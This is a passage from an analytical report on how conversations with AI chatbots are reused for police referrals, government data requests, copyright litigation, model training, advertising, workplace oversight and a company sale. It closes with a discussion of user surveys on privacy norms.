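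Anthropic has referred at least one user to the authorities. In September 2026, a woman in Florida told Claude she would attack the sheriff's office with a gun. Anthropic's automated monitoring flagged the messages, staff reviewed them, and the company contacted the authorities, who arrested her on a charge of making written threats. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* cites a Cybernews report in which she says she used Claude as a diary.

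That claim matters legally because, as the study notes, some laws against threats assume that the threat reached another person or that another person could have seen it. Courts would have to decide whether text written only to an AI meets that condition. If it qualifies only because a reviewer might read it, the company's monitoring will have helped make a private remark a crime.

In all three cases, the user came close to declaring a plan against a particular person or place. OpenAI's August 2025 threshold would probably also have covered the two ChatGPT users, so their cases are poor evidence that the looser threshold helps. The argument for loosening it depends on people like the Tumbler Ridge attacker, who apparently described no such plan, and OpenAI has not published an example of a referral that stopped such a person.

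Arrests also don't measure how many attacks the referrals prevented, because a court can convict someone for a threat they would never have carried out. OpenAI chose which cases to link to, and a mistaken referral would probably stay out of the news unless the person referred complained.

OpenAI has promised to publish a Community Safety Report every six months. The first is due in early 2027 and will cover the second half of 2026. The reports will include anonymised examples and "relevant data", but Rijo found no commitment to publish referrals by country. The most useful figure would be how many referrals the police investigated and found baseless. OpenAI may not know this, since the police have no general duty to tell the company the outcome.

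### How many referrals would be mistaken

Even a very accurate system would send the police to many harmless people, because attackers are so rare. Suppose, with invented figures, that a service has 100 million users and 100 of them are planning an attack. If the company refers 80% of the attackers and one in a million of its other users, it makes 80 correct referrals and about 100 mistaken ones. More than half of the people it reports are harmless, even though it leaves 99.9999% of its harmless users alone.

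Small changes in the assumptions make a large difference:

| Assumptions, for 100 million users | Correct referrals | Mistaken referrals | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 attackers, 80% caught, one mistake per million | 80 | 100 | 44% |
| Looser threshold: 90% caught, three mistakes per million | 90 | 300 | 23% |
| Only 10 attackers, 80% caught, one mistake per million | 8 | 100 | 7% |

The looser threshold catches 10 more attackers but also refers 200 more harmless people. Fewer than 5% of the 210 extra referrals are correct, compared with 23% of all referrals. The accuracy of the extra referrals is therefore a better basis for deciding whether to lower a threshold than the overall average.

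Whether identifying one more attacker justifies 20 mistaken referrals depends on what happens to those 20 people. Many of us would accept a short, polite visit from an officer if it meant stopping a school shooting. Fewer would accept weeks in custody, or armed officers at the door of someone in a mental health crisis. The company decides whether to refer a user but has little control over how the police respond, especially in another country.

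The real figures for ChatGPT limit how high the rate of mistaken referrals can be. O'Leary's letter mentions hundreds of millions of users. If there were only 200 million, some 200 referrals in a quarter would be about one per million users, so OpenAI can't be mistakenly referring many more than that. But the rate of mistakes per user is almost no guide to the accuracy of the referrals, because it would be tiny whether OpenAI was right or wrong about nearly all of the 200 people.

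Appeals can help a company find decisions it no longer stands by, as Anthropic's figures for account bans show. Its *Transparency Hub* reports that in the first half of 2026 the company banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, or about one for every nine appeals. People with a good case are more likely to appeal, so this ratio isn't the error rate for all bans. It is an even weaker guide to police referrals, which get much closer attention. The page doesn't give a count of those referrals.

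The example also oversimplifies by dividing users into attackers and harmless people. Some people who write to a chatbot about violence are angry, ill or undecided. A visit might bring one of them help but convince another never to confide in anyone again. Even afterwards, they are hard to sort, because when no attack happens, nobody can be sure whether the referral prevented one.

### What the companies' policies disclose

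Users who want to know what could get them reported have to rely on what AI companies publish. For *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?*, three evaluators read 27 public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI, which they collected in October 2026.

The team starts from the principle that a company should use a conversation only to answer the user and must justify any other use. It accepts monitoring for misuse if the company discloses the scope and standards. Telling the police needs a stronger justification because it shares the conversation with a new recipient, and the purpose can change again, from preventing harm to punishing the user.

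The conditions for a justified referral come partly from American rules on when therapists, health providers and communications companies may break confidentiality to prevent harm. The team added some of its own, such as human review. It treats a few conditions as normally required, meaning that a company can depart from them only under narrow exceptions announced in advance. The study's main results are as follows:

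| Condition | Strength | Companies whose documents met it |
|---|---|---|
| Serious harm to life or physical safety | Required | OpenAI |
| Imminent harm | Normally required | OpenAI |
| Identifiable target | Normally required | None |
| A person reviews the facts before referral | Required | OpenAI |
| Deciding facts disclosed in advance | Required | None |
| Police referral only for risks to others, not self-harm | Recommended | OpenAI |
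| Only the necessary information handed over | Required | None fully; Microsoft promises "limited information" |
| Criteria and procedure announced in advance | Required | OpenAI, though without the deciding facts |
| User told after the danger has passed | Recommended | None |

OpenAI ranks well ahead of the other companies, but only if its April post takes precedence over its privacy policy. The post limits referrals to imminent and credible risks to other people. The privacy policy, updated later, still allows sharing with governments to protect rights and property, among other purposes. OpenAI does not tell users which document takes precedence. The team gave precedence to the post as the more specific document, and acknowledges that if the privacy policy takes precedence instead, no company has narrowed its referrals at all.

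A company's practice may also differ from its published policy. Anthropic's documents do not promise that a person will review a conversation before a referral, but staff did review one in the Florida case. Another company might promise a review and do it carelessly. All three evaluators agreed on 41 of 48 judgments, which suggests that they read the documents consistently, but they also co-wrote the study and followed the same guidelines.

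A reader could also reject the starting principle. The team calls it a moral choice, and nobody has shown that users expect a chatbot company to use their words only to reply. Someone who thinks a company that checks conversations for signs of violence has some obligation to possible victims would start from a different principle, and might find OpenAI's flexible criteria less worrying.

The team allows for cases like Tumbler Ridge. A company could refer a user even if there was no clear target or date, as long as the conversation revealed concrete preparations, such as getting a weapon, and a person had confirmed that the user intended to attack and had a realistic chance of carrying it out. This exception is narrower than a "potential risk" standard, and it would not cover someone who talked about shootings for months but never mentioned having a gun.

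The NYU Center on Tech Policy's proposal similarly would not give companies a general duty to monitor conversations for threats. Such a duty would push companies to read more conversations and keep them longer, whereas one limited to threats they have already found would let them collect less.

Child-safety reporting suggests that the difference may be smaller in practice. American law requires companies to report apparent child sexual abuse material once they know about it, but they search for it even though the law does not require them to. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026 to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which passes reports on to the police, and Anthropic made 15,079. A 2024 work by Grossman and colleagues, cited in the contextual-integrity study, documented poor-quality reports and overloaded police in this system.

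More than four-fifths of Anthropic's reports came from matching uploaded files against known images, which leaves little to interpret. No equivalent database exists for threats. If a law required companies to report violent language on the same terms, each report would rest on much weaker evidence, and the police would have to work out which ones were serious.

### Government requests

OpenAI's *Government User Data Request Policy*, in force since January 2026, applies when a government initiates a request for user data. Except in emergencies, American authorities need a warrant or its equivalent for the content of conversations, and at least a subpoena or similar order for details such as a name or payment records. OpenAI normally tells users before it hands over their data, unless the law forbids this. None of the six companies promises as much after a referral.

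The number of requests has risen quickly. In the table, the figures in brackets count the requests for which OpenAI disclosed data. The row for 2026 gives only requests received.

| Period | Account details and other non-content data | Content | Emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 57 (43) | 13 (10) | 1 (1) |
| July–December 2025 | 224 (146) | 75 (62) | 10 (1) |
| January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |

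The figures for 2024 and 2025 come from two editions of OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data*, and those for 2026 come from its transparency page. The total rose about elevenfold from the first period to the last, from 71 to 794. User growth probably explains only part of the increase. Police have learned that suspects talk to chatbots, and detectives who find useful evidence this way will request data again. Some warrants may also follow from OpenAI's own referrals, since a tip gives investigators a reason to request the rest of the account's data.

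A rise like this shows that governments increasingly want AI records, but not that safety logs have come to be used for policing. OpenAI does not report saved chats separately from copies kept only to detect misuse. It also does not list the offences under investigation, so readers could not detect a shift from murder to petty theft.

The number of requests understates how many people they affect. In the second half of 2025, the 146 non-content requests that produced data covered 307 accounts. The table also leaves out national security demands, which American law lets companies report only in ranges. OpenAI reported a range of 0 to 249 for that half-year.

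OpenAI now seems to contact the police about emergencies more often than the police contact it. It made over 200 referrals in one quarter, while governments had sent 28 emergency requests in the previous six months. It disclosed data for only one of the ten emergency requests it received in late 2025. Perhaps it had no relevant data for the others, or perhaps the police failed to convince it that there was an emergency, whereas it can make a referral based on its own judgment.

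Other providers' figures are hard to compare. Anthropic received no requests in the first half of 2025. Its *Government Requests Report* for the second half lists two requests for content and 20 for other data. Anthropic provided data in response to both content requests and seven of the others. Investigators also made seven requests for the company to preserve data from 29 accounts while they obtained a legal order.

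OpenAI's American company will keep data for up to 90 days after a preservation request, and for another 90 if the authorities extend it. A safety log that it would normally delete after 30 days could therefore last about six months without anyone having shown a court a reason to see it.

Microsoft received 27,412 police requests about consumer accounts in the second half of 2025 and disclosed content in 5.14% of cases, or about 1,400, according to its *Government Requests for Customer Data Report*. These totals cover all of Microsoft's consumer services, including email, file storage and Xbox, and the report's summary does not list the Copilot chatbot separately. The totals suggest that AI conversations are still a small source of evidence compared with older online services.

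Only 190 further requests concerned Microsoft's larger business and government customers. Microsoft tries to refer the police to the customer, and Anthropic prefers this too. If the police wanted to see the accounts clerk's session with the firm's agent, they would probably ask the firm, and the request would not appear in any provider's statistics. Deployers generally don't publish such figures, so almost nothing is known about the demand for their logs.

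*Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence* (Abdalla, 2026) summarises a discussion at the Global Network Initiative, whose members include technology companies and civil society groups. Participants noted that governments can obtain data only if a company has kept it, and that it also matters whether the data can be linked to a particular user. Agents could expose more to such demands, since some can see a user's email, browsing history and login credentials. If a company keeps temporary chats for 30 days to catch misuse, the government can also obtain them with a warrant during that time.

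### Whether referral is function creep

One view is that referring users to the police fulfills the purpose of safety monitoring. Closing an account at most keeps an attacker off one service, and it doesn't protect the victim. The Tumbler Ridge attacker used another account. OpenAI's April post describes the aim as reducing the use of its services for violence or other harm, and warning the police about a planned killing serves that aim.

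The opposing argument is that this is function creep, because monitoring began as a way to enforce a company's rules, usually by banning users, and became a source of leads for the police. The conversation may well have been ordinary chat history, but the flag that singled it out was a safety record. Each change also looked small. "Imminent threat" became "potential risk of imminent violence", and users learned of the new criteria only after the company had been applying them for some time. This is close to what Koops means by an imperceptible change.

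The first answer is more convincing for specific, imminent threats that a person has reviewed, because most people would expect safety monitoring to cover them. OpenAI had also said publicly in August 2025 that it might report such threats. The second answer better fits the lower threshold for referral. Referrals came to depend somewhat less on plans that users had revealed and more on predictions of what they might do, and the public had no chance to debate this change until after eight people had died. So far there is no sign that OpenAI refers people for theft or drug use, though its privacy policy might allow it.

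When police compel a company to hand over a safety log for an ordinary investigation, they put the log to a secondary use. This is less clearly function creep, because the power to demand records is much older than chatbots and OpenAI publishes its rules for responding. As with TraceTogether, users may be surprised to learn that the power already existed.

Punishing people for their words alone is the hardest use of a referral to defend as safety, because the referral has served its purpose once the police establish that nobody is in danger. The study therefore proposes a separate review by a judge before prosecutors can use a referred conversation to punish the user for the conversation itself, modelled on American limits on using addiction treatment records in criminal cases. The judge could check whether the referral met the conditions and whether the person had done anything beyond writing,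 such as preparing an attack. Evidence of other crimes would go through the ordinary procedures. In the Florida case, prosecutors would have to explain to a judge why what the woman typed to Claude warranted punishment as well as a police visit.

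## Reuse of AI conversations in lawsuits, product development, workplaces and sales

Opposing lawyers, product teams, employers and corporate buyers have obtained AI conversations or the right to use them. Most of these conversations were ordinary chat history, but in a copyright case against OpenAI, a court also ordered the company to keep copies that it held partly for safety and would normally have deleted within 30 days.

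### The order that suspended deletion

The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for copying millions of its articles to build ChatGPT. One issue is how often ChatGPT repeats or draws on those articles in its answers, and the evidence is in users' conversations. In January 2025, the Times and other publishers asked the court to make OpenAI preserve conversations that contained their work. OpenAI replied that it had no way to save only those conversations, according to the publishers' July 2026 motion (News Plaintiffs, 2026).

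On 13 May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all output logs it would otherwise delete. She wanted to find out whether deleted chats contained a disproportionate share of the evidence. District Judge Sidney Stein left the order in place in June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he thought it a "permissible inference" that some users delete chats because they are infringing copyright. Some may, but people also delete chats about their health or their marriage.

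The order covered deleted ChatGPT conversations and API data that OpenAI would normally remove within 30 days. As OpenAI told its customers, the order did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise, and it did not affect API customers with zero-retention agreements because OpenAI stored none of their data. Individual users were the most exposed because they can't get such agreements.

Many of these records, such as temporary chats and abuse-monitoring logs, were oversight logs. Wang's order made OpenAI keep them for a copyright lawsuit. OpenAI later searched its "30-day tables" at least once for a court-ordered sampling exercise. These tables hold logs in searchable form until OpenAI deletes or compresses them. The publishers redacted the results in the public version of their motion.

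OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted chats ended on 26 September 2025, under the US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). OpenAI still has to keep the data it had already preserved. MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025) lists an exception for data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. A temporary chat that an American had in June 2025 could therefore still exist.

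It is uncertain how many such chats OpenAI saved. The News Plaintiffs allege that it considered how to comply with the order, decided it would be hard, and kept deleting chats. OpenAI disputes their account of the case and accuses them of trying to "rewrite history", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026). If the plaintiffs are right, OpenAI saved fewer deleted chats than users had reason to fear.

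### Twenty million conversations

The publishers also wanted to examine users' conversations. They first demanded 1.4 billion, according to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*. They later asked for 120 million, then accepted OpenAI's proposal of 20 million as a first step. The sample covers December 2022 to November 2024. It excludes temporary chats, deleted chats and Enterprise accounts, as the law firm Anderson Kill notes, so it consists of ordinary chat history.

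OpenAI then changed its position and offered to search the sample for conversations involving the publishers and hand over only those. In November 2025 Wang (2025) ordered it to produce all 20 million conversations after removing identifying details. She cited a California case in which Anthropic had agreed to provide a sample of five million records. In December she ordered OpenAI to give the same logs to a group of authors who were also suing, as OpenAI (2025) noted in a later filing.

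The dispute was partly about which conversations were relevant. OpenAI (2025) wrote in its objection that more than 99.99% of them had nothing to do with the publishers' claims, and that the publishers conceded this. By that figure, fewer than 2,000 of the 20 million were relevant. But measuring how often ChatGPT repeats news articles also requires the conversations in which it doesn't. If OpenAI had handed over only the conversations it found relevant, the publishers would also have had to trust its search, and they now accuse the company of misleading the court for two years about what it could search.

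Stein upheld Wang's orders in January 2026. OpenAI had relied on a case about wiretaps, but he thought ChatGPT users had a weaker claim to privacy than people whose calls the government had recorded. Users had given their conversations to OpenAI voluntarily, and the company kept them in the normal course of business. This reasoning resembles the third-party doctrine, which the Supreme Court narrowed in Chatrie five months later. Chatrie does not undo Stein's ruling because it concerns government searches, not evidence that private parties exchange.

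Removing the identifying details caused a separate dispute. OpenAI's AI redaction tool made more than 19 billion deletions in the sample it delivered in December 2025. Wang calculated that this came to over a thousand per conversation and called the data "unusable". OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions on 22 January, a week before the deadline for gathering evidence. The publishers complain that it still blanks out many of their own names and web addresses.

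Wang was right that heavy redaction defeats the purpose, but with light redaction, someone who describes a rare illness, a small town and an unusual job may still be recognisable. Much of the users' protection therefore comes from limits on who can read the logs. The case has a strict confidentiality order, and OpenAI says its access controls are designed to stop the Times from copying or printing material that isn't directly relevant.

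### The further 88 million

On 9 March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce two more sets of conversations, one of 78 million and one of 10 million, according to the order as quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang just issued an important ruling on discovery disputes* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) also gives the combined figure of 88 million. Adding the original 20 million makes a total of 108 million, which Christakis mistakenly describes as "a further 108 million". The number of different conversations could be slightly lower, because OpenAI told the court that all the sets came from the same body of data.

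The set of 78 million conversations resembles an oversight log more than the original sample does, because OpenAI assembled it to check its models' behaviour, although the concern was copyright and not safety. The set was for Project Giraffe, an internal effort to measure how often the models repeated copyrighted text and to build a filter to prevent it. OpenAI had collected the conversations and removed personal details by June 2023.

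A company that tests its model this way creates evidence that an opponent in a lawsuit can demand. That could discourage companies from testing, or at least from keeping the test data. Safety research raises the same problem. A company might keep millions of conversations to study how often its model encourages self-harm, then have to give them to a bereaved family's lawyers. The family would have a strong case for seeing them, since they would bear directly on whether the company knew of the danger.

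OpenAI resisted handing over the 78 million conversations for months, partly on privacy grounds. In May 2026 it told the publishers that the set had been on a computer they could inspect since April 2025. The publishers suspect that OpenAI had hidden it there. The other explanation is that the company had lost track of the conversations, which would give users little more reason to trust it with their data.

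In early November 2026, the parties were still waiting for a ruling on whether training on the articles was fair use, as Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*. The publishers have also asked the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample of 20 million, and that request appears undecided.

These orders, like police demands for records, rest on a long-standing power, and Wang issued the main ones in public, so they hardly count as function creep. But they still put the records to a secondary use on a very large scale, and nearly all the people affected had nothing to do with the dispute.

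### Transcripts from users' own devices

Most people are more likely to see their chats used in a lawsuit or prosecution of their own. In 2026 The Washington Post reviewed public records and local news and found a dozen court cases from the previous two years that cited chatbot transcripts. Many of the transcripts came from users' devices, according to its article, which the Daily Herald reprinted as *Your boss, tech companies and police can read your chatbot conversations*. A Missouri man let an officer search his phone without a warrant, and a Michigan defendant's lawyer offered his client's devices. AI companies had reported users to the police in only a few cases.

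An officer who searches a phone usually finds the saved history that the app displays. Deleting a chat may keep it from the officer, even if the provider still has a copy. A shorter retention period for safety logs would have changed little in cases like those in Missouri and Michigan.

A dozen is certainly too low an estimate of how often this happens. Governments send OpenAI far more than a dozen requests for the content of conversations, though many will never lead to a trial. Reporters also can't easily find transcripts in sealed files or in disputes that settle early. The known cases tend to be dramatic. *When Conversations with AI Become Evidence* (Malkin, 2026) describes prosecutors citing the ChatGPT history of a man charged with starting the Palisades fire in Los Angeles, including a question about whether someone is at fault if a cigarette starts a fire.

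Two American rulings from February 2026 deal with people who used a chatbot to prepare their own legal case. In one, United States v. Heppner, a fraud defendant had used Claude to work on his defence, and federal agents seized the resulting documents. Judge Jed Rakoff in New York held that prosecutors could use them because Claude is not a lawyer and the defendant's lawyers had not told him to consult it. He also noted that Anthropic's privacy policy let the company train on conversations and disclose them to the authorities, so the defendant could not reasonably expect confidentiality.

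In Warner v. Gilbarco, a woman in Michigan was suing her former employer without a lawyer, and the magistrate judge refused the company's demand for records of her AI use. American law protects material that people prepare for a lawsuit. In his view, she had not given up that protection by typing into ChatGPT, because a chatbot is a tool and she had not shown the material to her opponent. The ruling may be compatible with the one in Heppner's case, since Heppner had lawyers and acted without them, while Warner was representing herself. But the two rulings treat the provider's role very differently, and Christakis regards the question as unsettled.

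In Heppner, it was enough for Rakoff that Anthropic's policy allowed it to train on the conversations or disclose them. He did not need to find that it had done either. When a provider reserves broad rights over conversations, users may lose some legal protection even if the provider never exercises those rights.

### Training, contract reviewers and advertising

Before August 2025, Anthropic did not train its general models on consumer chats unless users volunteered them, but it allowed itself to train misuse detectors on chats that its safety systems had flagged. Flagged chats were therefore among the first consumer conversations that the company could use for training.

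On 28 August 2025 Anthropic announced that it would train on consumer chats and coding sessions unless users opted out, and would keep the data for up to five years. Existing users had until 8 October to choose, and the setting was on by default. Business and API customers were exempt. The change applied only to new chats and to old ones that users reopened. Adding one line to a conversation from 2024 could therefore make everything the user had written in it under the earlier terms available for training.

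The new terms applied mainly to ordinary chat history, because a separate rule covers flagged chats. Anthropic gave far more notice than most companies do, and Koops's word "imperceptibly" hardly fits a change that every user had to click through. But a preset switch tends to lead people to agree without thinking about it.

OpenAI also shows chats to people whom users may not expect to read them. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a 404 Media investigation into Project Lily, in which OpenAI pays contractors to read conversations and rate the chatbot's replies. The contractors don't see usernames, but above the prompt they can see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, which sometimes shows how the person has used ChatGPT before and where they may live.

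OpenAI says that a model called Privacy Filter removes personal information before the contractors see a conversation. In its description of the model, OpenAI warns that it can miss unusual identifiers, especially when it has little context. The memory summary is a particular problem for the filter because it gathers scattered facts in one place. A user's job, illness and home town may each be harmless in separate chats but identify the user when they appear together.

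When 404 Media asked where OpenAI told users that people might read their chats, the company did not answer, and it pointed to a help page only after publication. Google displays a notice in Gemini that humans review some saved chats. Anthropic says human reviewers work with the chats of users who have allowed it. The contractors in Project Lily judge the quality of replies, which is product work, and they probably use ordinary chat history. It is unclear whether OpenAI keeps safety-flagged chats out of the project.

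The documented cases of conversations being used for advertising, at OpenAI and Meta, also involve chat history. Since December 2025, Meta has used people's conversations with its AI assistant in most countries to choose which advertisements and posts they see. It announced this more than two months in advance and said it would not choose advertisements based on conversations about certain subjects, such as health, religion and politics. Users can't turn this off, so they can avoid it only by not talking to the assistant.

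OpenAI and Anthropic say they don't share conversations with outside advertisers or sell data to them. A company could keep that promise and still use a conversation to choose which advertisements to show the user. Twitter targeted advertisements using phone numbers it had collected for security, but there is no public evidence that any AI provider has done the same with safety flags or abuse-monitoring logs.

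### Employers and agent logs

An employer that pays for its staff's AI accounts usually controls them. The Washington Post compares such accounts to work email and says Anthropic gives some administrators tools to view chats and files. Transcripts from Claude Code and Cowork are kept for six years by default, so a manager could in principle read what an employee asked an agent several years ago.

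There are few publicly documented cases of managers using AI records to appraise staff, and the clearest involves only metadata. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that Accenture, a consulting firm, was tracking how often some senior staff logged in to its AI tools and would consider their use of AI in promotion decisions. Accenture wanted people to use the tools more, so staff had a reason to log in often, whether or not it helped their work. There is no sign that the firm read prompts or repurposed a safety log.

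People outside the employer can also obtain prompts. In March 2025 the magazine New Scientist used freedom of information law to obtain the ChatGPT prompts that Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, had written in his official role. Among other things, he had asked which podcasts he should appear on. Ministers expect more scrutiny than ordinary officials, but public bodies hold ordinary officials' prompts too.

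There seems to be no well-documented case of an employer using an agent's tool-call logs to appraise or discipline an employee. This is only weak evidence that the practice is rare, because disciplinary meetings are private, many disputes settle, and employees may never learn which records a manager consulted. Agents that work for hours on their own are also fairly new in most offices.

Tool-call logs would be a poor basis for appraising employees. They show that an agent deleted a folder or paid an invoice, but the employee may only have asked it to tidy up. A manager would need to read the instructions and the agent's reasoning to judge who was responsible. The same log could help a wrongly blamed employee, which is a reason not to ban these records from workplace disputes entirely.

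### The sale of Character.AI

A new owner can acquire users' conversations without anyone asking the users again. Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters and companions, announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. It had faced lawsuits over the deaths of underage users. TechSpot reported in November that 42 state attorneys general had objected to a sale of users' chats. These chats are highly sensitive because many users treated the characters as friends or partners.

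In early December a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of more than $32 million, subject to court approval. According to Character.AI's announcement, the service will continue and user data will move with it, except for the accounts and data of users under 18. Adults will have their conversations transferred to a company they did not choose. Excluding minors is a real concession, but it depends on the company knowing who is under 18, and children often lie about their age.

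American bankruptcy law restricts the sale of personal data mainly when the company's privacy policy forbids it. Whether a sale leads to function creep depends on how the buyer uses the data. If the buyer runs the same service under the same terms, the use stays much the same. Training an unrelated model on the chats or using them for advertising would be a clearer change.

It is also unclear what will happen to Character.AI's safety records. The buyer would need them to keep banned users out and to follow up on users at risk. Lawyers in the cases about minors may also need some of them, so destroying all the records at the sale could harm the people the monitoring was supposed to protect.

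People have also sold AI conversations without the provider's involvement. In December 2025 the security firm Koi found that Urban VPN, a free browser extension, was copying users' conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and other chatbots and sharing them with a data company for marketing. A provider cannot prevent this by following its own retention rules.

### Breaches

A breach exposes records but is not function creep, because it does not change what the system is for. Christakis lists several kinds of incident, including open databases, leaks through sharing features and stolen credentials. In January 2025, the security firm Wiz found a database belonging to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek open on the internet. It held more than a million log entries, some containing users' chats. The longer a company keeps its logs, the more a breach can reveal, whatever the reason for keeping them.

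### The three questions applied

| Case | Did someone keep the record for safety? | Is the new use outside the original purpose? | Did users know the terms before they wrote? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preservation order against OpenAI | Partly. It covered temporary chats and API logs held to detect misuse | Yes, evidence about copyright | Only that legal duties could delay deletion |
| First 20 million ChatGPT conversations | No, saved chat history | Yes | Only in general terms |
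| Further 88 million | Not for safety, but OpenAI built the larger set to check its model for copying | Partly. The subject is the same, but opposing lawyers now have access | Only in general terms |
| Transcripts in court, including Heppner and Warner | No, mostly users' own copies | Yes | The courts' powers were public, but many users were probably unaware of them |
| Anthropic's training on consumer chats | Mostly no. Flagged chats have a separate rule | Yes for chat history that users kept for themselves | Yes for new chats, no for the older parts of reopened ones |
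| Project Lily | Probably not | Arguably not, if product improvement was a stated purpose | Doubtful. OpenAI pointed to a help page after publication |
| Advertising by OpenAI and Meta | No sign of it | Yes for chats that people began in order to get answers | Meta gave notice. OpenAI's use depends on the memory setting |
| Accenture's login counts | No | Unclear, since the firm was tracking adoption | Unclear |
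| Employers' use of agent tool calls | Sometimes | No documented case | Depends on the employer |
| Character.AI sale | Unclear for safety records | Depends on the buyer | Users did not know who the buyer would be |
| DeepSeek's open database | No, apparently operating logs | Exposure and not a new use | No |

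## Surveys of users and of people who keep the records

Users had little say in most of these uses of their conversations, so surveys are the main way to learn their views. In the survey closest to the subject of oversight logs, people judged whether it was appropriate to share their ChatGPT conversations for several purposes, including fighting terrorism and studying the risks of AI. Their answers hardly varied with the purpose, though the survey's format may partly explain this.

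### Thirty random scenarios each

Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, surveyed 300 ChatGPT users in the United States. Each of them read 30 short scenarios in which somebody had received their ChatGPT conversations. Software built each scenario by drawing one option at random for each of seven factors:

- the recipient, such as a hospital, a big tech company or a government agency
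- the recipient's location: the United States, the European Union or China
- the purpose, from a list of eight
- the conversations shared: all of them, or only those about work, relationships, health, or legal or ethical guidance
- whether the user had given consent before the collection, had only received notice of it, or knew nothing about it
- whether the conversations were anonymous
- whether they still contained personally identifying information.

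In one possible scenario, an insurance company in the EU has a user's conversations about health, along with the user's name, and wants to train future AI models on them. The user never knew that anyone was collecting the conversations.

Participants rated their agreement with the statement "This is an appropriate use of my ChatGPT data" from 0 to 100, where 50 was neutral. They also rated how much the use would concern them. Across all 9,000 judgments, appropriateness averaged 37.6, which is below neutral, and concern averaged 67.3.

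The team then estimated how many points each option added to or subtracted from the appropriateness rating, compared with a reference option for the same factor. Its statistical model gave each participant a separate starting level, because some people rate everything low. Chance is an unlikely explanation for an estimate only if the estimate is at least about twice its standard error.

| Option | Compared with | Change in appropriateness | Standard error |
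|---|---|---|---|
| Big tech company | Hospital | +1.28 | 1.07 |
| Insurance company | Hospital | +0.32 | 1.12 |
| Government agency | Hospital | −0.23 | 1.09 |
| Studying the risks of AI to society | Improving user experience with AI | +0.41 | 1.09 |
| Training future AI models | Improving user experience with AI | −0.38 | 1.16 |
| Personalizing advertising | Improving user experience with AI | −0.71 | 1.17 |
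| Fighting terrorism | Improving user experience with AI | −1.41 | 1.11 |
| User informed of the collection | User asked for consent in advance | −0.37 | 0.71 |
| User not informed | User asked for consent in advance | −4.15 | 0.76 |
| Not anonymous | Anonymous | −1.36 | 0.58 |
| Identifying information left in | Identifying information removed | −2.03 | 0.59 |

University researchers and charities scored much like the other recipients, and the three remaining purposes fell between −0.95 and +0.13.

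### Why purpose seemed not to matter

Acceptance was highest for studying the risks of AI and lowest for fighting terrorism, but the two were less than two points apart on a 100-point scale. Advertising and model training were in between. Chance could explain all of these differences. Taken at face value, the result means that a company gains almost no acceptance by saying that it shares conversations for safety rather than advertising.

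The sample was large enough to rule out big average differences within this format. Given the standard errors, the true gap between AI-risk research and counter-terrorism could be about four points but is very unlikely to be 20.

Yet the same people distinguished between uses when the team asked about them one at a time. On the same scale, their willingness to let their chat history be used averaged 47.7 for improving search results, 46.9 for product recommendations, 32.6 for content moderation on their social media and 26.6 for making their posts more popular. The team added these questions after registering its plan for the study, so they are weaker evidence than the scenarios. Still, a 21-point spread is hard to explain if people care only that the procedure is right, and not how their conversations are used.

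Participants may simply have skimmed. In a pilot, the team required people to spend at least five seconds on each scenario. Participants liked the survey less, and it took notably longer, so many must have been spending less than five seconds without the rule. The team dropped the rule and instead discarded responses completed in under nine minutes. Someone who skims 30 nearly identical paragraphs will miss details, which shrinks every estimate, including the one for consent.

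Random drawing also paired some recipients with unlikely purposes, such as a hospital with fighting terrorism. According to the theory of contextual integrity, people judge whether a flow of information fits its setting, so they might accept a hospital assessing mental health and a government agency fighting terrorism, but not the reverse. Averaging each purpose over seven recipients would hide such differences, and the team did not report tests of recipient and purpose together. The data are public and include roughly 160 ratings for each pair, so other researchers could run those tests.

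The study is also limited as evidence about oversight logs because its scenarios did not include the original reason for collecting the conversations, so participants never judged a change of purpose. No scenario described a provider checking its own records for misuse. The study therefore tests whether people accept sharing for safety, which is close to a referral, but does not test whether they accept monitoring that stays inside the company.

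### Notice and consent

Not telling users about the use had the largest effect of anything in the scenarios, at just over four points. Users who had only been notified rated the use almost as highly as users who had consented, and the difference of 0.37 points is well within chance. These figures suggest that telling users matters most, whereas Tran and colleagues conclude that asking for consent in advance does.

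This finding is fairly good news for safety monitoring. A company can't ask for consent to look for fraud, since the fraudsters would refuse, but it can tell everyone that it is looking. The finding is also consistent with the surveys of TraceTogether users, whose worries about secondary use depended mainly on how open they thought the government was.

However, notice and safeguards did not make sharing acceptable. The model predicts a rating of about 41, still below neutral, even when the user had consented, the conversations were anonymous and a hospital wanted them to improve the user's experience. Without notice or either safeguard, the predicted rating drops to about 34. People's general outlook mattered at least as much. Participants who were one standard deviation more worried than average about the privacy of their ChatGPT conversations gave ratings about five points lower.

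The participants all lived in the United States, came from an online research panel and were 36 years old on average. Men, Democrats and people with degrees were over-represented.

### Use has grown without trust

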